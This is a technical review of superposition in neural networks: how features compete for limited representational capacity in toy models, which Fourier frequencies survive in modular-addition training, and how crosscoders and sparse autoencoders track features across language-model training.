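The table shows what happens as the fifth feature becomes more important and nothing else changes.

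| Feature's importance | Capacity if the fifth is 0.2 | Capacity if the fifth is 0.5 | Capacity if the fifth is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Fifth feature | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| λ | 1.67 | 1.79 | 2.08 |
| Price (2λ²) | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.7 |

At an importance of 0.5, the fifth feature gets a tenth of a dimension, all of it from the two features that were already sharing. Its loss falls from 2.50 to 1.61, and the loss on each of those two rises from 1.67 to 1.96, so the total falls by about 0.30. The two most important features each keep a full dimension because taking capacity from them would still raise their loss by more than it would lower the loss on the others.

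The feature of importance 2 is protected only until the fifth feature's importance reaches 0.8, when λ reaches 2 and the protected feature starts to share as well. By the time the fifth feature's importance is 1, the feature of importance 2 has lost a twentieth of its dimension.

Removing a feature has the opposite effect. If the fifth feature has importance 0.5 and one of the features of importance 1 disappears, the other grows from 0.45 to 0.75 and the fifth from 0.10 to 0.25. Both expand into the space the removed feature left, as competing species might, but here the expansion follows from minimising one loss.

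With the same five importances and k below 3, the features of importance 4 and 2 would each get one dimension, as would one of the two features of importance 1. The other would get none, although the two are identical.

### A minimum useful share

When k is above 3, the quadratic network never drops any of a set of identical features. With 200 dimensions and 10,000 identical features, it would give each feature 0.02 of a dimension. But Guo and colleagues found that a ReLU network of the same width drops some of its 10,000 identical features, even though they are very sparse.

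Rewriting their formula in terms of capacity shows where the difference lies. Their theory assumes that the average overlap between represented features is as small as the geometry allows, so r equal features in m dimensions each have a capacity of m/r. At their settings, the error on a represented feature is then about 0.000088 divided by its capacity, and the error on a dropped feature is 0.0066.

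Below a capacity of about 0.013, a feature would be read less accurately with a direction than without one. Above that point, each increase in capacity improves accuracy by less than the one before. The best division under this formula gives each represented feature about 0.0265 of a dimension and the others nothing. As the layer narrows, fewer features are represented, but each keeps the same share. Representing all 10,000 features at 0.0265 each takes 265 dimensions, which is the critical width that the simple formula predicts.

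The price rule still holds here. Below the critical width, the price stays at about 0.125 per dimension, because each extra dimension makes room for about 38 more features on the same terms. Above it, every feature has a direction, so each feature's share grows with width and the price falls. The quadratic model gets the shape of the returns wrong for these networks, because a feature in a ReLU network needs a minimum amount of room to be worth representing.

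### Blocks of features

The formula for the quadratic model has no term for which features overlap, but the geometry still matters. Scherlis and colleagues proved that in any arrangement that uses all the available capacity, the features divide into blocks, and the arrows of each block lie in a subspace perpendicular to those of every other block. Features in different blocks therefore do not interfere.

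Within a block, the arrows form a tight frame, meaning that they cover all directions in their subspace equally. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by assigning red, green and blue to three arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane. For any arrow of length 1 in that plane, the squares of its dot products with the three colour arrows add up to 3/2.

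The capacities in a block must add up to the number of dimensions it occupies, which is a whole number. Within a block, a feature's capacity is proportional to its strength. Large blocks allow any division of capacity among their features, but the division fixes the relative lengths of the arrows. Small blocks allow fewer divisions, but the arrows in each block can be scaled independently of those in other blocks.

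The quadratic network puts all its partly represented features into one large block, while the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues often forms many small blocks, such as opposed pairs. Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network on six features, varying the importance of one feature and the sparsity of all six. In both networks, the varied feature went abruptly from dropped to fully represented as its importance rose if the features were dense, whereas sparse features shared dimensions.

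The two networks divided capacity differently, however. In the quadratic network, a feature's capacity rose smoothly with its importance. In the ReLU network it stayed close to ½ over a wide range of importance, presumably because the feature was one of an opposed pair that had a dimension to itself. With three dimensions, a feature in the ReLU network also shared its dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. By the formula for the quadratic network, a feature gets its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as each of the other five, however sparse the features are.

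### When features stop trading capacity

*Spectral Superposition* extends the block result and gives a condition for when features can trade capacity. Its main tool is the frame operator, a table of numbers built from all the feature directions:

F = W₁W₁ᵀ + W₂W₂ᵀ + …

F measures an arrow along each feature's direction, multiplies each feature's arrow by the corresponding measurement, and adds up the results. The sum usually points in a new direction, but for some arrows F changes only the length, by a factor called an eigenvalue. The arrows that share an eigenvalue make up an eigenspace.

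The paper's example has five features, each represented by an arrow of length 1 in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. F stretches arrows in the plane by a factor of 1.5 and arrows on the line by 2.

The central theorem is that if an arrangement's capacities add up to the full width, every feature lies entirely within one eigenspace, and its capacity is its strength divided by that eigenspace's eigenvalue. In the example, each feature in the triangle has capacity 1/1.5 = ⅔ and each feature in the pair has capacity 1/2 = ½, so the triangle's capacities add up to 2 and the pair's to 1.

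Small changes that keep all the capacity in use cannot alter these two totals. "Rock" can gain capacity from "paper" or "scissors" but not from "heads" or "tails". To move capacity between the two groups, the network would have to leave some capacity unused for a while, or change so much that the two eigenvalues became equal. By contrast, two opposed pairs with arrows of the same length share an eigenvalue and therefore an eigenspace, so capacity can move from one pair to the other.

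In the quadratic model, the ratio of a feature's strength to its capacity is its eigenvalue, so the marginal value of capacity is twice the eigenvalue squared. The partly represented features have equal marginal values, so they all lie in the same eigenspace, with eigenvalue λ, and form one large block. In the first version of the five-feature example, the eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 1.67. The feature of importance 2 joins the block when λ rises to equal its eigenvalue.

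*Spectral Superposition* uses 3,200 training runs of the ReLU toy network to test how close trained networks come to using their full capacity. Each run had 1,024 equally important features, and the runs covered widths from 16 to 512 and a range of sparsities. The features' capacities added up to nearly the full width across the runs, with a slightly larger shortfall when the features were very sparse. In the very sparse runs, a few features spread over several eigenspaces, so they could trade capacity with features in more than one group.

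A feature's individual maximum is the most capacity it could have given the frame operator, and these maxima add up to the layer's width. If the layer's capacities add up to 99 per cent of the width, the features that fall at least 10 per cent short of their maximum can account for at most 10 per cent of the total budget. A smaller total shortfall lowers that limit. The separation into groups that do not trade is therefore approximate in the toy networks, but it holds for most of the capacity. The paper verified full use of capacity only in toy models, so it does not establish that features in larger networks separate in the same way.

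## How does training settle which features win?

The price rule describes the best division of capacity, but gradient descent does not compare possible divisions. Starting from random weights, it may learn some features long before others or stop at a division that is not the best. Chance may also determine which of several equally good features it learns.

### Learning in sequence and in parallel

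Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, compared training with and without a shortage of representational capacity. They used 1,024 features and made feature i active with probability proportional to 1/i^a, so later features were rarer. The network had to output feature i multiplied by 1/i^b, so errors on later features also mattered less.

Without superposition, the network had one dimension per feature. The features then have no effect on one another, and gradient flow gives a separate equation for each. The network's multiplier for feature i grows as

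sᵢ(t) = (1 − e^(−λᵢt)) / i^b

Here t is training time, the number of steps times the learning rate, and λᵢ is proportional to how often feature i is active. At a = 1.1, feature 100 is about 158 times rarer than feature 1, so its multiplier takes about 158 times as long to get halfway to its target. At t = 1,000, the network had learned about 400 of the 1,024 features, and the multipliers for the rest were still near their starting values.

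The paper describes this as learning in order of importance, but λᵢ depends only on frequency. Importance determines how much an unlearned feature adds to the loss, not when the network learns it. The two orders match here because no feature was more important than a more frequent one.

At any moment in the middle of training, most of the loss comes from the long tail of features that the network has not reached yet. The loss therefore falls slowly, in proportion to t^(−α), with

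α = (a + 2b − 1)/a

At a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is about 0.09, so ten times as much training reduces the loss by only 19 per cent. The measured exponents matched the formula.

In the superposition version, the network had only 128, 256 or 512 dimensions for the same 1,024 features. Each feature had a fixed random direction of length 1, and training adjusted the biases and a matrix of weights that acted on the mixed activations. The errors on all the features now fell together, and α was about 1 for every combination of a and b tested, so ten times as much training reduces the loss about tenfold.

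The weights in the table learn at the same pace because each one handles a blend of common and rare features, so it can keep learning when rare features are absent. For a version without ReLU, Chen and colleagues calculated that all the weights converge at a single rate when features greatly outnumber dimensions. That calculation does not give the exponent of 1, which appears only with ReLU and biases, and they do not explain it.

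The speed-up also has limits. The formula for learning without superposition gives 1 whenever b = 0.5, the top of the range tested, and more than 1 beyond it. The tenfold advantage is therefore specific to the case where all features are equally important and the rare ones form a long tail. It is also temporary, because a network with a dimension for every feature eventually reaches zero loss, while a narrow one levels off at a loss that falls by about 60 per cent each time the width doubles.

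More importantly for the competition for capacity, the directions were fixed, so no feature could gain or lose strength in the embedding. When the researchers made the directions trainable, at a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponents stayed between 0.99 and 1.08 and the loss improved slightly. This confirms the speed but does not show which features kept their capacity. Guo and colleagues made all directions trainable from the start, and some features in their networks shrank almost to nothing.

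### Which frequencies survive

The best-known experiments on winners and losers use a task whose candidates can all be listed beforehand. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 59 numbers, so 50 + 20 = 11. Each number had its own embedding, a list of 128 trainable values, and a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons predicted the sum of two numbers from their embeddings.

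Networks solve this task by arranging the numbers in circles. A circle of frequency k puts the number t at an angle of 360kt/59 degrees, so consecutive numbers are about 6 degrees apart at frequency 1 and about 12 at frequency 2. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles. There are 29 different circles, because frequencies k and 59 − k give the same circle. Each circle is a feature that occupies a plane instead of a single direction.

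The random starting embedding contains a little of every frequency. Ding and colleagues measured each frequency's signal, the squared size of its component in the embedding, which is the counterpart of strength in the toy networks. During training, three to five signals stayed large and the others fell almost to zero.

The 29 candidate frequencies are equally suited to the task, like the identical features in the toy networks. Because 59 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable non-zero number turns any circle into any other and leaves every addition fact true.

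Ding and colleagues tested how much the starting embedding determines which frequencies survive. They trained 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings, giving every network new random weights elsewhere and a new choice of training examples. The share of runs in which a frequency survived had a correlation of 0.85 with its initial signal. They then changed the signal of a single frequency by hand before training. The frequency survived almost every time when they raised its signal well above the others, and rarely when they lowered it well below them. This second experiment is the stronger evidence because it changes only the initial signal.

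In another test, only two frequencies started with a substantial signal, and the rest started near zero. The larger of the two always survived, and the smaller survived more often the closer the two were in size. Sometimes, though, training revived a frequency that had started near zero instead of keeping the smaller of the two, so a large initial signal is a strong advantage but not a requirement.

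All the signals shrank in the first few steps because of weight decay, but those that shrank more slowly were more likely to survive. A linear classifier using each frequency's signal and rate of change at step 4 separated survivors from losers with 83.8 per cent accuracy. But with three to five survivors out of 29 frequencies, labelling every frequency a loser would be correct 83 to 90 per cent of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless survivors made up a larger share of its examples.

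### What was scarce

Ding and colleagues compare the embedding dimension to an ecosystem's total resources. Consistent with this, more frequencies survived as they widened the embedding from 16 to 128 dimensions. More also survived when the clock had more positions.

But the embedding had enough room to represent every circle without superposition. All 29 circles need 58 dimensions to lie at right angles to each other, and the standard network had 128. The three to five that remained after training need at most ten. Ding and colleagues also froze a random embedding and trained only the rest of the network. Loss on new examples was sharply lower once the embedding had at least 59 dimensions, because for any frequency, some linear projection of it is then a perfect circle.

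Weight decay is a more likely source of the scarcity. With no weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to learn the general rule. As the researchers increased it, fewer frequencies survived. So even though there was space for every frequency, one survived only if the loss gradient strengthened it enough to offset the continual shrinkage from weight decay.

The timing fits this account. The loss gradient on the embedding peaked around step 100 and was close to zero by step 1,000, after which weight decay dominated. Once the leading frequencies have removed most of the error, the gradient is too weak to maintain the others, and they fade. A frequency can therefore lose without any other frequency acting on it directly.

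### Why several survive together

One circle is enough in principle, because every sum has its own angle, but in practice the angles are too close together. Suppose a network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from the true sum. On a circle of frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.994. Adding a circle of frequency 20 separates the two, because they are 122 degrees apart on it. The highest-scoring wrong answer is then three positions away, with a total of 1.944 against 2 for the correct one, a gap about ten times as large as before.

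Ding and colleagues tested this by removing all but one, two or three of the frequencies. The network could not do the task with one, still had a considerable loss with two, and came close to zero loss with three. In later experiments, they removed frequencies before training began. When they left only the two eventual winners, the network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with those two alone. When they left only the strongest winner, training revived other frequencies and the network ended with four. When they left one or two frequencies picked at random, it ended with at least three. So three frequencies are not strictly necessary, but networks rarely end with fewer unless they start with a particularly good pair.

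In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed networks for addition on a clock with 23 numbers, gave each 128 neurons of the same size, and varied only the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight, and lower still with all 11. The frequencies therefore help each other reduce the loss, though each additional one leaves less loss for the next to remove.

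### Equations for the rise and fall

Ding and colleagues compared frequencies to species, then tried to describe the frequencies' signals with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting populations. Each equation has a term for every population and for every product of two populations. With 29 frequencies, each signal's equation has 29 single terms and 435 products, so the full set has more than 13,000 coefficients.

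The fitted equations had an R² (the share of the variation they account for) close to 1. But when the researchers used them to compute a whole trajectory from its starting point, the errors built up and the calculation became unstable. Fitting the rate of change at each step uses the true signals at that step, while computing a trajectory carries each small error into the next step, where the product terms can magnify it. A thousand steps of training also give only about a thousand points per equation, and neighbouring points on a smooth curve are almost the same. With 464 coefficients per equation, many quite different sets of equations can match those points.

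Dropping the products left a linear equation,

dx/dt = Ax + b

where x is the list of signals, A is a table of coefficients and b is a list of constants. This has 30 coefficients per signal, and it tracked the trajectories well. Ding and colleagues then used Lasso regression, which penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The fit remained good with very few coefficients left. Some of these were positive, which they interpret as collaboration between two frequencies, and others were negative, which they interpret as competition.

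They also give a reason why a linear equation might suffice. In very wide networks, the weights move so little that the network's output changes almost linearly with them, so training follows linear equations. Weight decay is another reason, since on its own it shrinks every signal at a constant proportional rate, which is also linear.

The linear equation describes the curves compactly, but it is weak evidence about which frequency affects which. Most of the 29 signals fall smoothly towards zero along similar paths, so a regression can often use one losing frequency in place of another. A negative coefficient may only mean that one signal was rising while another fell.

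### A race inside each neuron

Later theory describes the early contest more exactly. He et al. studied a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on the 23-number clock. Each neuron's random starting weights contained all 11 possible frequencies, but after training the neuron responded to only one.

To explain this, they analysed a version in which each neuron squares its input, and all the weights start small. For each frequency, a neuron has an input wave of size α and an output wave of size β. It also has a mismatch D, an angle that measures how far the positions of the two waves are from the relationship that solves the task. Early in training, the sizes follow

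dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

where p is here the number of positions on the clock. Training also reduces D towards zero. A well-matched frequency grows fastest, one with a mismatch of 60 degrees grows at half the rate for its size, and one with a mismatch above 90 degrees shrinks until its waves have turned far enough.

Under these equations, small initial differences become large because a frequency grows faster as it gets larger. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron both have D = 0 and α equal to √2 times β, and one starts 10 per cent larger than the other. By the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown only tenfold, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.1 to 11. If all the frequencies start at the same size, He and colleagues prove that the one with the smallest mismatch wins with high probability.

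At this stage, the equations for each frequency do not depend on any other frequency, so the winner does not hold the others back. In what He and colleagues call a lottery ticket mechanism, each frequency's random starting weights are its ticket, and one ticket is the best.

He and colleagues trained a network with weight decay on three quarters of the possible sums. The network first memorized the training examples, and each neuron still contained several frequencies. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the strongest one kept growing, and accuracy on unseen sums rose steeply. This delayed improvement on new examples is known as grokking.

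A frequency that loses in one neuron can win in another, and in the 512-neuron network every frequency won somewhere. If each neuron picks one of 11 frequencies independently and with equal chances, the probability that all 512 miss a given frequency is practically zero. With only ten neurons it would be about 39 per cent. In contrast, the networks trained by Ding and colleagues dropped most frequencies altogether. Those networks had a trainable embedding shared by all the neurons and much larger starting weights, among other differences, so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible.

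### When some features are worth more

In ordinary modular addition, all frequencies are equally useful, so those experiments cannot show how much a frequency's usefulness affects whether it wins. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) changed the task so that some frequencies were more useful than others. The network had to output a fixed pattern of numbers, shifted along by the sum, instead of the sum itself. Any such pattern is a combination of waves of different frequencies, and a frequency with a larger wave accounts for more of the output.

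Their theory applies to networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. At first all neurons are dormant, meaning too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron turns towards whatever would best reduce the remaining error, which they call maximizing its utility, and slowly grows. The first to reach a substantial size becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and so the utility of every dormant neuron, and another round begins. The loss therefore falls in steps with long flat stretches between them.

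In one experiment, the clock had 20 positions and the pattern contained three waves, with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The size of the coefficients determined the order in which the network learned the waves, largest first. The formula gives a loss of 6.56 at the start, 1.56 after the network learns the first wave, 0.31 after the second and zero after the third. The network had enough neurons for all three waves, so it eventually learned them all.

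The same theory can show how merit and starting point trade off. In this network, a dormant neuron that has already turned in its best direction takes a time proportional to

(1/s − 1)/U

to become active, where s is its starting length and U is its utility. For short starting lengths, doubling the utility therefore makes up for halving the starting length. The best possible utility grows with the cube of a wave's coefficient, so a wave with twice the coefficient has eight times the utility. A neuron aligned with it could start nearly eight times shorter and still activate no later.

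The starting length matters much less in networks where each neuron's output depends on a product of two weights instead of three. The time is then proportional to ln(1/s)/U, so starting at a length of 0.001 instead of 0.01 makes the wait 1.5 times as long, compared with about ten times as long in the modular-addition network. With small starting weights, merit therefore outweighs starting length more easily in the simpler network.

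Kunin and colleagues proved that their account matches gradient flow exactly for one simple kind of linear network, as its starting weights approach zero, but they did not prove this for other networks. For modular addition, they made simplifying assumptions and checked the result by simulation. They also note that real loss curves often have no visible steps.

### Merit against starting point

A candidate with a better starting point can win over one with more merit. A follow-up by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, replaced the clock with other systems in which two elements combine to give a third. One of these was S₄, the 24 ways of reordering four objects. The counterparts of the frequencies are irreducible representations, which, unlike the circles, differ in size. In S₄, the ones that a neuron can learn have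 one, two or three dimensions.

Early in training, a neuron devoted to a one-dimensional representation can reduce the loss more than a neuron devoted to a larger one. By the paper's bound, a three-dimensional representation can achieve at most about 58 per cent as much. The networks nevertheless learned larger representations more often. A larger representation has more components in the random starting weights, so its typical initial squared size is proportional to its dimension. Early growth then amplified this initial advantage.

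Of the three kinds of evidence, the clearest comes from modular addition and related tasks. For commutative systems such as clock arithmetic, He and colleagues proved that the representation with the initial lead wins almost surely, and that each representation is equally likely to win over random starts. Their result for S₄ is experimental. In both cases the competition is settled separately in each neuron, and a wide network can cover all the representations.

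Random initial weights can also lead features to share a neuron even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Lecomte and colleagues in which chance alignments in the initial weights left several features on one neuron in such a layer.

The outcome of training depends on the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, as well as on the starting weights and the data. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add on a 31-number clock, with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers. With Adam, a widely used training method that scales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, the first layer ended up using the equivalent of 154 neurons. Rescaling the gradients so that every neuron in that layer received one of the same size raised this to 254. Both networks used the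 same circle-based method, and accuracy on new sums was 99.8 per cent with ordinary Adam and 97.6 per cent with the rescaling.

The neurons that dropped out had gradients that were small compared with weight decay. Nearly all the neurons in the layer were in use when the network first fitted its training examples, but the number fell during the delay before it learned the general rule. Sager and colleagues could also reverse the process by switching a trained network to equalized gradients, which brought the unused neurons back into use without reducing accuracy. These are neurons and not features, but Ding and colleagues saw a similar condition for survival in their frequencies, which lasted if they had enough support from the loss to resist shrinkage.

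Merit therefore predicts the winners well when features differ widely in frequency or in how much they reduce the loss, provided the starting weights give none of them a large lead. When features have equal merit, the starting weights largely determine which ones win, and the S₄ results show that a systematic head start can outweigh a moderate difference in merit. The starting weights have less influence on how many features survive, as with the identical features that Guo and colleagues studied. In the modular-addition networks, that number changed with weight decay and width.

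## Does the contest appear in larger networks and when the data change?

Researchers choose the features in a toy network, so they can see which ones have no direction. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, and the closest thing to one is its vocabulary. The last part of the model, called the head, is a table of weights with one vector for each token. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its vector with the final activations, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Tokens far outnumber dimensions, and anyone with the weights can measure every token's vector. Liu and colleagues therefore treated tokens as features to test whether language models drop some of them, as narrow toy networks drop features, or keep them all and let their vectors overlap.

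### Weight decay as a dial

They began with toy networks in which they could produce either outcome. Most had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. Feature i was active with probability proportional to 1/i^α, and each input had one active feature on average. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than ½ (a strength above ¼). In the networks that dropped features, the lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the exact cutoff matters little.

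For every frequency distribution that Liu and colleagues tried, weight decay controlled the fraction of features that the network represented. With enough ordinary decay, the network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the most frequent ones, which they call weak superposition. Even stronger decay removed features that could have had a dimension to themselves, leaving part of the layer unused. With negative decay, which pulls every vector towards length 1 instead of towards zero, the network represented nearly every feature, with overlaps, which they call strong superposition.

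Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from the dropped features, and this part of the loss is 4/3 times the sum of their probabilities. When α is 1, a network that keeps the 10 most frequent of 1,000 features has a loss of about 0.81, and a network ten times as wide, which keeps the top 100, has about half that loss, 0.41. The losses of the trained networks closely matched this kind of sum.

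Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlap. When features greatly outnumber the m dimensions, the minimum total squared overlap averages about 1/m per pair of features. Doubling the width therefore halves the squared overlap, and the loss falls with it. In networks with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as proportional to 1/m^a and found a to be 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three quite different frequency distributions. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition also had lower loss.

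Frequent features were still represented better. Roughly m²/2 of them, or about 300 in a layer of width m = 25, had vectors longer than 1, and their average squared overlap was close to the minimum. Rarer features had shorter vectors and overlapped more. When frequencies fell very steeply, with α above about 1.5, these rarer features appeared to account for most of the loss, and the loss fell faster than 1/m as m grew.

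A network that pulls every vector towards length 1 can hardly drop a feature, so these runs show how strong superposition affects the loss, but not whether ordinary training would produce it. It might do so in many of these networks, because the rough formula of Guo and colleagues for equally common features puts the critical width for these settings at about 7, below the narrowest layer in the 1,000-feature runs.

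### Token vectors in four families of language models

Liu and colleagues then measured the heads of models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. Every token vector in every model had a length above zero, so they concluded that the models represent all their tokens and are in strong superposition. After they scaled the vectors to length 1, the average squared overlap between them fell roughly as 1/m, though the measurements were too noisy to fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, within the range where the toy network's loss falls as 1/m.

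They also measured each model's loss on four collections of text. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Even a perfect model cannot bring this to zero, because text is not fully predictable. They therefore fitted

loss = C/m^a + constant

with a single C and a single a for all the models, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fitted a was 0.91 ± 0.04. At that value, doubling the width removes about 47 per cent of the part of the loss that depends on size, compared with 50 per cent under an exact 1/m law. For Chinchilla, a series of models that other researchers had trained to study scaling, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

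On this evidence, the limited space in these models mostly causes interference between tokens, and few tokens, if any, lose their direction altogether. That would put the heads in the full representation regime. But each part of the evidence has a weakness.

The fit to the loss is the most striking result, but the wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues accept that processing in the layers contributes to the loss too, but argue that in models of sensible proportions the two contributions should shrink at similar rates, which would leave an exponent near 1. Shi and colleagues object that the measurements support an interpretation of the head but do not identify what makes the loss fall across the whole network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

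The overlap measurement is weaker, because a head full of random vectors would pass the same test.

A vector's non-zero length is also an uncertain sign that the model represents the feature. In the toy network, a zero vector drops a feature, but in a language model's output head it gives the token a score of 0, which is not especially low. To make a rare token unlikely, the model needs a vector that usually gives it a negative score. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why language models keep every token without a rule pulling the vectors towards length 1. A rare token's vector may therefore do little except keep that token's probability down.

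Tokens may also be the wrong unit. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the head's vectors from a shared set of directions in three Pythia models and in OLMo-2-7B, another open model. They used an average of only 1 to 2 per cent of the directions for each token, and the reconstruction accounted for 81 to 92 per cent of the variation. In Pythia-160M, simple classifiers could tell from a token's vector whether the token belonged to a category such as nouns for animals, with a median accuracy of 0.87 across 35 categories, where guessing gives 0.5. So "cat" and "dog" probably have overlapping vectors partly because they fit the same places in a sentence. Some of the overlap in a head is useful, so counting all of it as interference overstates the harm.

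### Counting features inside the layers

A feature such as "this text is in French" belongs to the layers before the head, where features can't be counted from a vocabulary. Researchers look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list has its own direction, which researchers treat as a feature.

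Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used this method to measure superposition. They took pᵢ to be feature i's share of the total activation in the list, and calculated an effective number of features:

F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four features with equal shares count as 4, but if one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, they count as about 2.6. In toy networks with 20 features and five dimensions, this count had a correlation of 0.94 with the count calculated from the networks' own weights.

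In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 extracted features were active, and the effective number of features was 5,600. A plot in the same paper shows a peak nearer 10,000 for that layer. Both 5,600 and 10,000 are more than ten times the number of neurons in the layer, so the measurement suggests heavy superposition but is not a precise count.

The extraction method also makes features compete. The autoencoder's loss is its reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the total activation in the list. A candidate feature gets a place only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, which Bereska and colleagues describe as explicit competition. Raising the penalty therefore yields fewer features from the same network. In their tests on small networks, the effective number kept growing with the length of the list when the penalty was weak, levelled off at intermediate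 settings, and collapsed when the penalty was very strong. They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings instead of reading the numbers as literal counts.

Some of Bereska and colleagues' comparisons agree with the toy models. Small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that reverse or sort a short sequence use their features on nearly every input, so there is little of the sparsity that superposition relies on. They needed about 12 effective features to reverse a sequence and 10 to sort one. When the researchers narrowed the layer below those numbers, performance collapsed and the features did not go into superposition.

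Bereska and colleagues trained image classifiers on images altered to cause mistakes. The effect on the number of features depended on how much room the network had relative to the difficulty of the task. The training up to doubled the number of features when there were two classes to tell apart, but cut it by up to 60 per cent, mostly in the early layers, when there were ten. Networks with a single layer of eight units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 units gained them. A toy model would also predict that new features displace old ones only when a layer is short of room. But Bereska and colleagues counted features before and after training and did not follow individual ones, so their data do not show displacement directly.

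### Which features fade as a language model trains

To follow one feature through training, researchers need to find it in many copies of the model saved along the way. Separate autoencoders would number the features differently in each copy. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features for all the copies but gives each feature a separate vector in each. Researchers use the length of that vector as a proxy for the feature's strength at that point in training.

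Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied one crosscoder to 32 training checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each model. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and peaked at various later times.

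Most features in the later group stayed. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present wherever its vector was longer than 0.3, and most were present in more than 60 per cent of the copies. Because 20 of the 32 copies come from the first 10,000 steps, a feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present in only 21 copies, or 66 per cent. So most of the features that formed around then must have lasted nearly to the end of training.

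Simple features tended to appear first. Those that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a passage is repeating and help predict how it continues, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For 100 randomly chosen features, the correlation between when a feature peaked and its complexity, as rated by a language model, was only 0.31.

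These results show little evidence that learned features displace each other. Most of the features that faded came from the random initialization, and most of those that training built survived. In the early contest between frequencies in modular addition, most of the losing frequencies also came from the initial weights.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found more turnover using a different measure. They estimated how much switching off a feature would harm a model's choice of the correct verb form, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". They then divided each feature's effect in each copy of the model by the sum of its effects in all the copies. The table gives these shares for four features of Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training.

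| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word-piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular word-pieces became less important, and detectors for grammatical classes became more important. This shift continued after 4 billion tokens, although the model's accuracy on the verb task hardly changed from then on. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, early features often served a single language, and later ones more often worked across several.

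A feature's share can fall without the feature losing capacity. Each feature's shares add up to 1, so if its effect grows at one stage and stays constant at another, its share at the second stage falls. The measure also covers only one kind of grammar task, and a feature could matter less for that task while keeping its direction.

The crosscoder's penalty and limited size also affect what researchers see. The penalty pushes a feature's vector towards zero in any copy where the feature contributes little, which makes fading easy to spot but can make a weak feature look absent. Bayazit and colleagues gave their crosscoders 16,384 places for features, shared across all the copies. When the copies were further apart in training, more of those places went to features that never became active, so there were fewer usable features where the model had changed more.

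He, Shen and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on which copies are used. They fitted crosscoders to the weights of the head instead of to activations, so they needed no sample of text. In Pythia-1B, 24 per cent of the features peaked early and decayed. When they refitted the crosscoder using only the copies from step 256 onwards, only 0.02 per cent did, so most of the apparent turnover came from the first 0.2 per cent of training. In Pythia-6.9B nearly all the head's features persisted, and in OLMo-2-7B most emerged late. The proportions also changed with the length of the crosscoder's list and the strength of its penalty.

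A feature can also have room before the model uses it, so a model's answers are a poor guide to when the feature gained that room. At training step 512, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the final activations of Pythia-6.9B whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own output head still chose between the two verb forms at chance. When He, Shen and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the output head learned, a faster head closed a similar gap sooner, and the final losses were almost the same.

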